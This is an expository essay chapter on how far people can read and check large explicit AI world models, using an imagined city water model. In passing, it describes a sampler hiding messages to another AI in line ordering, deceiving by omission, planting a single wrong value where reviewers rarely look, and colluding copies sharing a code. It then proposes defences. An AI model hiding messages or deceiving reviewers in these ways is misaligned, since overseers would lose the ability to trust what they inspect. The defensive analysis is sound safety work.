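Longer programs can harm people's understanding. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game that had the same structure as noughts and crosses but looked different, so that few would recognise it. A learning system had produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. All participants practised on positions with the correct answers, and half also saw explanations based on the rules. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online.

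The rule for winning in one move made no difference. The rule for winning in two moves, which was to choose a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none, helped. The strategy for winning in three moves consisted of seven rules once every step was written out, and the people who had studied it got worse at those positions. Ai and colleagues think these people had learned only part of it.

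From such results, Ai and colleagues propose a limit on the number of possible programs among which a learner must find the right one:

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of concepts, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the largest number of rules everyone in the group can understand. In the game, m was 4 and both p and j were 2, so each rule had 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms. Two rules allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow 34 billion. Ai and colleagues estimated n from how participants described their strategies, and got two for the online group and four for a group of students. They predict harm when the number of possible programs exceeds B. They also predict no benefit unless applying the rules takes less mental work than solving the problem without them, which would explain why the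 one-move rule didn't help.

The formula is a conjecture with little support. Only one strategy exceeded the limit, so we can't tell from the data where between two rules and seven the harm begins. The student group had only 13 members, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The participants also had to apply the rules from memory, whereas those in the experiments by Lage and colleagues stayed accurate with up to ten lines in front of them. An engineer with the model on her screen is closer to the participants in Lage's experiments, but partial understanding is still a danger because she can't keep a million lines in view.

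### The time to read a million lines

Guidance on careful code inspection often recommends reading no more than 200 lines an hour. In a 2009 analysis of two large sets of small programs, Kemerer and Paulk found that developers who reviewed their own code at that pace caught more than half of the defects. The developers still missed a good share, even though the programs were short and they had written the code themselves.

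If the city's graph has one line per node, the sum is

1,000,000 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour = 5,000 hours,

or almost three working years for one sampled hypothesis. A thousand samples would take 5 million hours if someone read each from the beginning. A team could divide the lines, but then no member would have read the whole.

The template changes the sum considerably:

| Part of the city's model | Lines | Reading time |
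|---|---|---|
| General rules | 60 | 18 minutes |
| Exceptions, such as private wells | 2,000 | 10 hours |
| Table of facts, one row per household | 200,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Whole graph, one line per node | 1,000,000 | 5,000 hours |

An engineer could read the rules in a morning and the exceptions by the end of the next day. The facts would take her more than half a year to read, but each is a simple claim, such as what a pipe is made of, and she could compare them with the city's records or spot-check them. If a sampler can produce such a template, the part that most needs an expert's judgement is short enough to read. If the subject has few general rules, most of the text will look like the bottom row of the table.

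### Reading the differences between hypotheses

Rival hypotheses usually have much in common, so a person doesn't have to read each one in full. The town's leak and backflow graphs differ in one arrow and in the mechanism for contamination. After reading one, the engineer needs only a minute or two to read the other.

The saving grows with the number of samples. Suppose each explanation takes 50 lines for each of the city's 20 uncertain districts. The engineer reads the shared text once, which takes about 5,000 hours, and then reads 2,000 lines of alternatives (20 × 2 × 50), which takes 10 hours. Reading all the million or so combinations separately would take more than 5 billion hours. In a template, the two explanations might be two short rules with a list of the districts where each applies, and reading the alternatives would take minutes.

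This works only if the sampler uses a fixed vocabulary and a standard order, or if the comparison can recognise equivalent rules. Otherwise, when one sample calls a variable "low_pressure" and the next calls it "pressure_deficit", or lists the same rules in a different order, a program that compares the texts will report differences where the content is the same.

A comparison also hides whatever the samples have in common. The missing chlorine would not appear in a list of differences between the town's two graphs. Someone still has to read the shared text at least once, because an error there affects every hypothesis in the posterior. The engineer can learn from the differences which rival explanations the sampler gives substantial probability, but she also needs to know the assumptions they share.

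### Review when code arrives faster than people can read

A Scientist AI would produce hypotheses much faster than people could read them, and software companies already face a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

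The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by half. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share with an uncommented human approval stayed at about half.

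The usual signs of trouble did not appear. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate could have stayed steady because the standard for merging became more lenient. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so the figures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The share of undone changes can also fall because the total number of changes grows. He and colleagues note the same limits and say they cannot rule out harm to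 quality.

This reassurance applies poorly to hypotheses about rare harms. Faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer within days, and someone then fixes it. But if a water model understates the risk of a shutdown the city has never tried, nothing will go wrong until the city tries it. A low rate of correction would then show only that no one has tested the model where it is wrong.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people and AI wrote together closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. The rate of human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines also declined,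 which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line.

### XCON and the upkeep of explicit rules

Even if people can read a program's rules, they have to read them again when the rules change. XCON, one of the first commercially successful expert systems, used if-then rules to check whether orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers were complete and to work out how the parts fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version in the late 1970s, and it had roughly 750 rules when Digital began to use it. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, who studied its maintenance, reported that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year.

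XCON's maintainers found it harder and harder to change, even though anyone could read a single rule and its 6,200 rules were few compared with the city's million nodes. The system still performed satisfactorily. The difficulty arose partly because the rules did not state the order in which they were supposed to act, so maintainers had to work it out from conditions scattered across many rules. Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new rule language called RIME, which grouped the rules by subproblem and made the steps of the procedure explicit.

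If the city's model changed at XCON's rate, half a million lines would be new each year. Reading them would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one engineer can do in a year, and someone would still have to check whether the older half made sense beside the new rules. Digital's maintainers could at least ask a colleague why a rule existed. A neural sampler can replace an entire hypothesis overnight when new data arrive. The engineer will then have to start reading again from the beginning, unless the sampler keeps the old structure wherever the data allow.

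## Does reading every part show what the whole will do?

Someone may read every rule in a model and still not know what the model predicts. The rules of a large model can interact in more ways than a person, or sometimes a computer, can work through, and its variable names can suggest meanings that the model doesn't support. Some kinds of model keep the computation manageable, and some tests catch some of the misleading names, but neither solution works in every case. So even if the water engineer spent the years needed to read the whole city's graph, she might not know what will happen when a pump stops.

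### From clear rules to unclear predictions

Inference means calculating the probability of one variable in a graph, often given the values of some of the others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in causal graphs is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. In the worst cases, the time every known method takes to solve them grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

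A person can understand every node in a graph and still be unable to tell what the whole graph will do. Suppose a city has 300 valves, each open or shut with probability ½, and 1,000 safety rules such as "valve 12 is open, or valve 40 is shut, or valve 7 is open". The graph has a node for each valve, a node for each rule, and a chain of further nodes that ends in one called "all rules hold". Anyone can understand any of these nodes in a few seconds. But the last node has a probability above zero only if some setting of the valves satisfies all 1,000 rules, and there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, settings. Good software can quickly determine whether such a setting exists for many sets of rules, but no known method can do so quickly for all of them.

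The exact probability is even harder to find than a yes or no. Every setting of the valves is equally likely, so

P(all rules hold) = (number of settings that satisfy every rule) ÷ 2³⁰⁰,

and anyone who calculates this probability has counted the solutions of the puzzle. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as such counting in general. Estimates don't escape the problem either. A method that always came within a factor of two of the true probability would at least distinguish zero from more than zero, and would therefore solve the original puzzle.

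Simulation avoids part of the difficulty. A hundred thousand runs of the town's program were enough to estimate a 1 per cent risk of illness, and the same number would be enough for a much larger graph. But a harm with a probability of one in a million would probably not occur in any of those runs. Simulation can also fail when there is evidence to account for. If there have been 300 reports of illness and the engineer wants to know which main has burst, she can use only the runs that reproduce those reports, and there may be none.

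Programs can be harder to predict than graphs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a general method for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. For example, a ten-line program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and switch off a pump when it finds one. Each line would be simple, but whether the pump ever stops would depend on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

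### Programs and graphs that avoid the worst case

The sampler's language does not have to allow programs like this. If every loop runs over a finite table and every variable has a finite number of values, the program always finishes. A computer could then in principle try every case, so Rice's theorem no longer applies. The city's template meets this condition because it goes through its 200,000 rows once and stops. But such a program can still contain the valve puzzle, so trying every case might take longer than the age of the universe.

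For graphs, much depends on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. In a tree, only one route connects any two nodes, so a computer can start at the ends and summarise each branch in a few numbers. For any other graph, the computer first sorts the nodes into overlapping groups. Each node must appear in at least one group with all its direct causes. The groups must form a tree, and those that contain any given node must be connected within it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the nodes are sorted to make that group as small as possible.

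The town's leak graph needs only three groups:

- pump failure, pipe leak, low pressure
- low pressure, pipe leak, contamination
- contamination, illness

The largest group has three nodes, so the treewidth is 2, and the computer needs no table with more than 2³ = 8 rows. For n true-or-false nodes and a treewidth of w, the work is roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. A city whose pipes branch like a tree might have a treewidth of 10. With a million nodes, the work would be about 2 billion steps, which an ordinary computer completes in seconds.

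Engineers build loops into water mains so that one burst does not cut off everyone beyond it. Suppose the streets form a grid of 100 by 100, and the pressure at each crossing depends on the pressure at the neighbouring crossings upstream. The treewidth is then at least 100, so the largest table needs at least 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows. A shared cause, such as a drought that affects every household, raises the treewidth by at most one, because the computer can add the drought node to every group.

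The structure of the subject largely determines whether exact answers are practical to compute, and the people who design the sampler can't choose the structure of the city. They can require a simpler model, but it may leave out connections that matter. A certificate can let a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search, but some program still has to find the answer first. When nobody can find a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety guarantee to be an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, as long as the estimate converges with more computation. The engineer would still need to know how far the current estimate might be from the final one.

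### The cost of explaining one decision

Explaining a decision can be hard even when the model makes the decision quickly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, neural networks and linear models, which add up weighted inputs and apply a cut-off. The comparison covers models that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. For example, a model might use sensor readings to decide whether the city should tell residents to boil their water. The engineer could ask four questions about such a decision, and the difficulty of each depends on the type of model:

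| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of readings that would have to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular readings guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of readings that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Given these readings, how many of the possible cases lead to a warning? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

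"Fast" means the time grows only moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

Every question is easier to answer for decision trees than for neural networks. The explicit form makes analysis by software easier, but none of these results measures what a person understands. Barceló and colleagues make the same point, and add that their results concern worst cases and single decisions. They also found, under a standard assumption, that the first question is harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

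The advantage may not extend to causal graphs. Decision trees and neural networks both produce a decision quickly once they have the inputs, but computing even one probability from a causal graph may take a very long time. For the city, running a neural network once could take far less computation than exact inference in a graph that people can read. This is one reason the Scientist AI plan has a separate inference machine.

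A sampler also produces many hypotheses, and someone has to explain their combined answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies a similar problem, explaining the decision that several decision trees make together. Most of the explanation questions stay manageable when there are few trees, but finding the smallest set of readings that guarantees the answer is hard even for one tree. How hard it is to explain an answer therefore depends on how many hypotheses contribute to it and how large each one is.

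Even the written steps of one decision tree can mislead a reader. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever any of 20 sensors detects contamination. A decision tree tests the sensors one at a time, so its longest path to an alarm includes 19 sensors that detected nothing, followed by one that detected contamination. Every step on this path is true, but the last one alone is enough to explain the alarm. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that every decision tree that represents such a rule exactly has a path like this.

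Redundant steps are also common in practice. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) identifies one in a textbook example with only three paths. Izza and colleagues also found redundant steps in 55 to 75 per cent of the paths in published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. In one path, three of the five tests were unnecessary. Some larger trees had a path with more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones. Izza and colleagues warn that redundant steps could distract a doctor from the symptoms that determine a diagnosis.

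A computer can remove the redundant conditions from a path in a tree almost instantly. It drops one condition and checks whether any path to a different decision could now apply. If one could, it puts the condition back. It then does the same for each remaining condition. No condition can be dropped from the resulting explanation, but a different explanation might be shorter. Finding the shortest one is the hard question in the table. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) still describes how much computation explanations require as poorly understood, even for models whose workings are fully accessible.

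### Names that promise too much

Readers rely on names to understand what the parts of a model mean. In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, the name may convince people that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether anyone would still be convinced.

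The names a sampler gives its nodes can mislead in the same way. Suppose the town's records contain no tests for bacteria, only readings of how cloudy the water is. The sampler might create a node that follows the cloudiness and call it "contamination". The engineer would probably accept the arrow from contamination to illness without question, although cloudy water after a repair may contain only harmless rust. If the node were called G0034, she would ask what it measured.

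Labels can also be missing. One objection to readable world models, from an online debate about brain-like AI, concerns a hypothetical model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion weighted connections. One connection might record that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but the reader would see only two node numbers and a weight. A plan would be a list of perhaps a few thousand nodes, and nobody could tell from the list whether the plan would kill people. Working out what the nodes mean would be a huge research project, and if the model kept learning, the nodes would change before the project was finished.

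This objection is strongest against systems that form their own concepts from raw data. If a sampler has to use a supplied vocabulary of pipes, pumps and pressures, many of its nodes will start with a clear meaning. But the brevity prior doesn't favor clear names, and a complex subject may require concepts that people have no words for.

A hypothesis could also carry content that its readers don't see. In many modelling languages, swapping two neighbouring lines doesn't change the predictions. A million lines can be split into 500,000 neighbouring pairs, and the order of each pair can carry one bit, which is enough to hide about 60,000 characters of text. An untrustworthy sampler could use such details to pass a message to another AI system, even though every line looks innocent to a human reader.

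The brevity prior discourages padding, and a correct sampler would choose equally good versions equally often, without favouring those that spell out a message. A simpler precaution is to sort the lines into a standard order and round the numbers before anyone uses the hypothesis. None of these measures prevents deception by omission, and the prior favours a hypothesis that leaves out chlorine dosing unless the data show chlorine's effect.

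### Translation into English and back

In the translation test that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, one translator could turn the town's leak graph into English sentences, such as "if the pressure is low and a pipe leaks, the water becomes contaminated in one week out of five". A second translator, who has not seen the graph, would then build a new graph from the sentences. If both graphs gave nearly the same probabilities for every question tested, the hypothesis would pass.

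This test would catch a weight matrix at the contamination node, unless the translators just read out the numbers. It would also remove messages hidden in the order of the lines, because the second translator would not reproduce that order. The translators have to be independent, because two copies of one AI system might share a code that looks like ordinary English.

But misleading names would pass. If "contamination" really means cloudiness, the English sentence will still say that contamination causes illness, and the second graph will repeat the mistake. Even "G0034" could pass, because a translator can write "G0034 makes illness more likely" without knowing what G0034 means. To catch these faults, someone has to connect the node to something outside the model. The engineer could use the hypothesis to infer which taps are contaminated this week and send samples from them to a laboratory.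 If bacteria turn up no more often there than elsewhere, the name is wrong.

The valve puzzle would also pass the test, since its 1,000 rules are already almost English, but a perfect translation would be just as hard to solve as the original. Small errors could also matter. If "about one in five" comes back as 0.19 instead of 0.20, the difference hardly matters for one household but could change the city's forecast by hundreds of cases. The second graph therefore has to match the first in its predictions for the whole city as well as in each rule.

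### Absurd conclusions from readable entries

SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that health services use to record diagnoses and procedures, is a large explicit model that people have read and corrected for years. By 2009, it contained more than 289,000 active concepts and 1.5 million relations. Its "is a" relations place narrow concepts under broader ones, such as pneumonia under lung disease. Many concepts also have logical definitions, which a program called a classifier uses to derive further relations.

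Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, examined commonly used SNOMED CT concepts for two practical projects. They found major problems with concepts as central as heart attack, diabetes and high blood pressure. Most were systematic, and some came from basic errors in the patterns used to define concepts, particularly in anatomy.

Confusing "is a" with "part of" can produce conclusions of this sort. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, found that the vocabulary mixed the two relations and that such errors impeded formal reasoning. The same could happen in the city's water model if someone entered "a valve is a pump" instead of "a valve is part of a pump". Under another rule, a district loses pressure when a pump fails. Both entries look reasonable at a glance, but together they imply that the failure of any small valve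 cuts the pressure to a whole district.

Rector and colleagues often needed the classifier to identify the cause of an error. They changed the entry they suspected, ran the classifier again, and checked that the wrong conclusions disappeared while the others stayed the same. They concluded that their projects could not rely on the hierarchies as they stood, but that the hierarchies could be corrected systematically. They call the work preliminary and do not claim to have found every error. Still, it suggests that a sensible way to inspect a large hypothesis is to read its conclusions as well as its entries and trace any absurd conclusion back to its source.

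A classifier detects contradictions, so it will miss a false statement that contradicts nothing else in the vocabulary. A reader who guesses a concept's logical definition from its name may also be wrong. *Dissimilarities in the Logical Modeling of Apparently Similar Concepts in SNOMED CT* starts from examples of similarly worded concepts that had different logical definitions.

Errors persisted long after these studies. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, used 407 missing and 48 wrong "is a" relations that experts had confirmed. They studied the September 2023 edition, which had 370,014 concepts. The total number of errors is probably higher, because experts had judged only samples of the possible missing relations that software had flagged.

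Hao and colleagues measured how these errors affected searches through the records of about 7 million patients. A search for a diagnosis also returns patients with any narrower diagnosis, so one missing relation can affect searches for every category above it. For example, the 2019 edition did not list inflammation of the anterior tibial vein under inflammation of the tibial vein. If, to use invented numbers, 900 patients were recorded under the broader diagnosis and another 100 only under the narrower one, a search for the broader diagnosis would have missed one patient in ten. Someone who read either entry alone would have seen nothing wrong. Across the confirmed errors, missing relations made searches overlook relevant patients and wrong relations made them return irrelevant ones. Both effects were statistically significant.

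### An epidemic model with 940 inputs

CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19 in 2020. It simulates individual people who meet in places such as homes, schools and workplaces. The code has 940 input parameters, and a reader can't tell from the list which matter most.

Researchers investigated this by varying the inputs. Many parameters, such as those for vaccination, played no role in simulations of COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 to examine, then narrowed these to 19. They ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three parameters explained about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and about two thirds in the other: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and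 the delay before people with symptoms isolate.

The researchers chose a range for each parameter from data or expert judgement, but the relative uncertainty in the predictions was about three times that of the inputs in one scenario and twice in the other. In the first scenario, the average prediction was almost double the 8,700 deaths in Imperial's original report. An expert could have approved each input without expecting such uncertain predictions.

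The researchers ruled out most of the other 921 parameters before the main tests and looked at only two scenarios, so the analysis does not prove that the 921 never matter. The method also did not depend on readable code, because someone could vary the inputs of an opaque model in the same way. The explicit form helped because the inputs had names and the model's builders could say which ones it used. Even so, the simulations did not match the course of actual deaths well in either scenario, and part of the error may come from processes that the code leaves out. The original code also gave exactly the published results in one cloud computing environment but not on a Linux machine, so even the full text of a program may not determine its output.

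### Perfect chess without reasons

Chess endgame tablebases show that every entry in a model can be right without explaining anything. They give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A computer builds them backwards from checkmate, first finding the positions where one move gives mate, then those where every move lets the opponent mate on the next move, and so on. This makes it easy to check any entry against the entries for the positions one move later.

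Some of these positions take more than 500 moves to win. If a player asks why the first move is correct, the table can only show the next position, and then the one after that. It contains no reasons such as "this keeps the rook away from the pawn". The British grandmaster John Nunn worked out some of these reasons by studying tablebases for smaller endings, and explained them in books. This took a great deal of expert work, and the longest wins may have no explanation short enough to be useful.

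The engineer could have the same problem with a computed list of risks for the city's 200,000 households. Every figure might be correct, but she would still have to find out which pipes and rules put a given street at risk.

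## Can a person inspect only the part that matters?

An engineer who wants to know why one street is at risk can usually ignore most of the city's model. Software can extract the part that affects the answer, and if her question is narrow, she may be able to read that part in under an hour. If the question concerns the whole city, the whole model may be relevant. She can then read a random sample of it, ask an AI system which statements its answer depends on, or study a smaller model that summarises the large one. These methods save much of the reading, but none of them guarantees that the parts she skips are sound.

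### Cutting a graph down to one question

A slice is the part of a graph or program that can affect the answer to a given question. To find it in a causal graph, a computer keeps the variable in the question, any observed variables, and all their ancestors, meaning their direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. It drops the rest. For example, if the question is whether the town's water is contaminated, and nobody has any information about illness, the illness node can't change the answer.

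Observations can remove more nodes. The computer draws a line between any two remaining nodes if one directly causes the other or if both directly affect a third remaining node. It then deletes the observed nodes with their lines and keeps whatever is still connected to the variable in the question. Suppose a laboratory has confirmed contamination, and the question is whether residents will fall ill. The pump, the pressure and the leak affect illness only through contamination, so all three drop out and the engineer has one mechanism left to read.

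An observation can also return nodes to the slice. If an engineer wants to know whether a pipe leaks and has no readings, the slice is the leak node alone. Once a gauge shows low pressure, the pump matters too, because a failed pump would explain the low pressure and make a leak less likely. She then needs the mechanisms for the leak, the pump and the pressure.

Suppose 40 other households in the city lie between one home and the main. Their pressure, leaks and contamination can affect the water further along the pipe, but whether their residents drink the water or fall ill doesn't affect the home. The slice for the home's risk of illness therefore has three nodes for each of these households and five for the home, or 40 × 3 + 5 = 125 nodes. If 300 other households supplied from the same reservoir report illness, their reports are evidence about the reservoir, so the slice may grow by 300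 × 125 = 37,500 nodes.

| Question | Nodes in the slice | Reading time at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone in this home fall ill? | 125 | 38 minutes |
| The same, given 300 reports of illness elsewhere | up to about 37,600 | 188 hours |
| How many people in the city will fall ill? | 1,000,000 | 5,000 hours |

The second row understates how much of the graph is relevant, because it omits the evidence that the other households reported nothing. If the engineer includes that evidence, nearly the whole graph is relevant. For the last question, every node is relevant because each can affect someone's illness.

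The template makes this less daunting. For one home, the engineer reads the 60 lines of general rules, 41 rows of the table of facts and any exceptions for those households. For the whole city, she reads the same 60 lines of rules but needs all 200,000 rows. Slicing therefore reduces the number of facts she has to read but hardly shortens the rules.

A slice is reliable only if the arrows that define it are correct. Suppose a gauge in the town shows low pressure, and the question is whether the water is contaminated. The slice of the leak graph contains four of the graph's five nodes. The slice of the backflow graph contains only the mechanism for contamination, because that graph has no arrow from leak to contamination. If that arrow should be there, the slice wrongly omits the leak. The engineer can guard against this by comparing the slices of rival hypotheses for the same question, but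 this won't help if all the hypotheses lack the arrow.

### Slicing a program

The computer scientist Mark Weiser described program slicing in 1981. A slicer works backwards from a chosen variable. It keeps each line that sets a value the variable depends on, along with the conditions that decide whether those lines run, and deletes the rest. The shorter program still computes the same value for that variable. Weiser also found that programmers debugging unfamiliar code already group lines this way, even when the lines are scattered, so slices seem to suit the way people read. But no general method can find the shortest possible slice, for much the same reason that Rice's theorem holds, so practical slicers keep some lines that don't matter.

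When a program makes random choices, a slicer may have to keep a line that never assigns a value to the variable being inspected. *A Theory of Slicing for Probabilistic Control-Flow Graphs* (2017) gives two short examples, both of which draw random numbers x and y and return x. The first program discards every run in which y is below 2. A slicer can delete that line because it doesn't change the relative probabilities of x's values. The second discards every run in which x + y is below 5. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 3, x can now only be 2 or 3, so the line has to stay. A loop that never ends for some values of x also changes these probabilities, because only finished runs count.

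A slicer for ordinary programs could therefore delete a line that changes the answer. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) describes such links as indirect dependencies that the syntax doesn't directly show, and points to slicing methods that account for them. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) works forward from each random choice, building a smaller program with the steps that lead from that choice to the later choices it affects. An engineer who doubted one number could use such a slice to see how far an error in it would spread.

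### Reading a random sample

If the slice is still too long, the engineer can read a random sample of its mechanisms. Suppose a share p of them is faulty and she picks n at random. The chance that she reads at least one faulty mechanism is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one mechanism in a thousand is faulty and a person reads 3,000 chosen at random, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty mechanism. The reading takes 15 hours. The chance doesn't depend on the size of the model, so 15 hours would also be enough for a model of a billion nodes. If she finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one mechanism in a thousand is faulty.

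In a model with a million mechanisms, however, that still allows for almost 1,000 faults. If there is only one, her chance of reading it is 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to read 950,000. The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one of 1,000 faults falls from 95 to 78 per cent. She will also miss any fault that arises only from the way several reasonable mechanisms combine.

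Random reading works best against faults that repeat. If one of the five general rules in the city's template is wrong, the error appears in a fifth of the unfolded mechanisms, and a sample of 14 will include it with a probability of 96 per cent. Deliberate faults are the hardest to catch this way, because a person who tampers with a hypothesis, or a sampler that has learned to deceive, may need only one wrong number at one important valve. The engineer can draw her sample after the hypothesis is final, so that nobody can place the fault where she won't look, but her chance of finding it is still only 0.3 per cent, a risk an attacker might accept.

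She can do better by reading more where an error would do more harm. Suppose that 10,000 mechanisms describe pumps, mains and treatment works that each serve at least 1,000 households. If she uses half of her 3,000 readings on them, her chance of reading a single fault among them is 15 per cent, 50 times higher than before, but her chance of reading a single fault anywhere else falls to about 0.15 per cent. With 50 hours to spare, she could read all 10,000.

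It is hard to know where an error would do harm. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they select invoices with a probability proportional to their recorded value. This works well for catching inflated invoices, but the more someone understates an invoice, the less likely the auditor is to pick it. Similarly, if the engineer uses the model to decide which parts are important, a fault that makes a treatment plant look unimportant also makes her less likely to read about it. She should base some of her sampling weights on sources outside the model, such as records of past incidents, and choose part of the sample at random.

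### The Explainer and its traces

A trained model can also choose what a person reads. In the 2026 design for a Scientist AI, this is the job of a component that Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer. With the town's numbers, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Someone asks the system for the probability that residents will fall ill if the pump stops.
2. The Explainer proposes a few statements that might help to answer the question, such as "water becomes contaminated only where a pipe leaks". It can also propose a structure, such as a chain or a graph, that says which statements depend on which.
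3. The Predictor, the network that returns probabilities, judges the statements. It gives this one a probability of 0.7. It also puts the risk of illness at 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.10 if it is false.
4. The system draws "true" or "false" at random with those probabilities, many times over, and averages the results. The average approaches the town's averaged risk of 0.037. It can do the same with other sets of statements and average over those too.
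5. The system can return the statements together with the number. This record is the explanation trace.

The Explainer decides which statements to consider, but not whether they are true. If the question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself as a statement. For example, if a contractor has reported that the pipes are sound, "the pipes are sound" becomes a separate statement, so the engineer can ask how much confidence the system assigns to it.

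In this design, a person can read only part of a causal model, because the models have far too many variables to list. Bengio and colleagues treat a model as a program that takes one variable and returns its mechanism, so the engineer could ask for the mechanism behind contamination.

An explanation can sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training discourages this. Suppose the Predictor gave the risk as 0.005 while its own probabilities for the statements implied 0.037. The training objective penalises this contradiction. A false assurance of safety that is plausible at each step but harmful in its conclusion would therefore incur some penalty in training.

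This is a good reason to expect consistent traces, but a consistent trace can still be useless or incomplete. The Explainer might output "the pump was serviced last month". If the Predictor's risk estimate is 0.037 whether or not that is true, the trace is consistent but the statement explains nothing. The engineer could spot this from the two equal numbers. She would have more trouble noticing that a trace omits chlorine, because its figures could still agree. The penalty also applies during training and doesn't guarantee consistency for any single answer. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, in which case there is no trace to read.

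Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a deeper gap, since the network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements and that would never appear in a trace. They also consider a hidden process inside the network that gives coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process would have to make coordinated errors across many questions, which they expect to be very rare among the networks that training could produce. That reply belongs to a separate argument about training and doesn't give the engineer anything more to read. The paper reports no experiments with an Explainer.

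### Asking why, again and again

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues wanted the system to begin with a summary and let a person, or another AI, ask for the justification of each argument in it, as scientists do when they review each other's work. To keep the explanations readable, they suggested training the system to look for short ones that greatly reduce uncertainty about the answer. The 2026 paper defines the trace more precisely but says less about follow-up questions. The two ideas can be combined, because a person can ask about any statement in a trace.

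Suppose each explanation has five statements, and the engineer can ask for an explanation of any statement, down to ten levels. The full tree contains about 12 million statements. If she follows one branch and reads all five statements at each level, she reads only 50, so she can trace a doubtful claim to its most basic assumptions in an afternoon.

Her chance of finding a fault depends heavily on how she chooses which branch to follow. If the only fault is in one statement at the tenth level and she chooses at random, she'll reach it about once in two million attempts. If the fault makes every statement above it look slightly wrong, she can follow her doubts and find it in ten steps. But a fault deep in the tree may leave the summary looking normal. In proposals for AI debate, a second AI system would point out the weak branch.

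Questioning can also reveal only so much. Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that the inference machine's quick answer, which people can't read, would often be more precise than the explanation. If the quick answer is 0.050 and the explanation supports 0.037, the engineer can see the gap, but she can't tell from the gap alone whether the network has detected something real that the explanation leaves out or has made an error.

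### A small model that stands for a large one

Engineers often use summaries of complex systems. A summary model with five variables for each of the city's 20 districts has 100 nodes, and the engineer could read it in half an hour. It would record, for example, the share of taps with low pressure in a district instead of the pressure at each tap. She can trust it only if its predictions match the detailed model's, both for normal conditions and for what happens when someone intervenes.

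*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) states the condition simply: intervening on the summary should give the same result as summarising the detailed model after the intervention. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give an exact version, which in simplified notation is

τ(D(u, i)) = S(τ′(u), ω(i))

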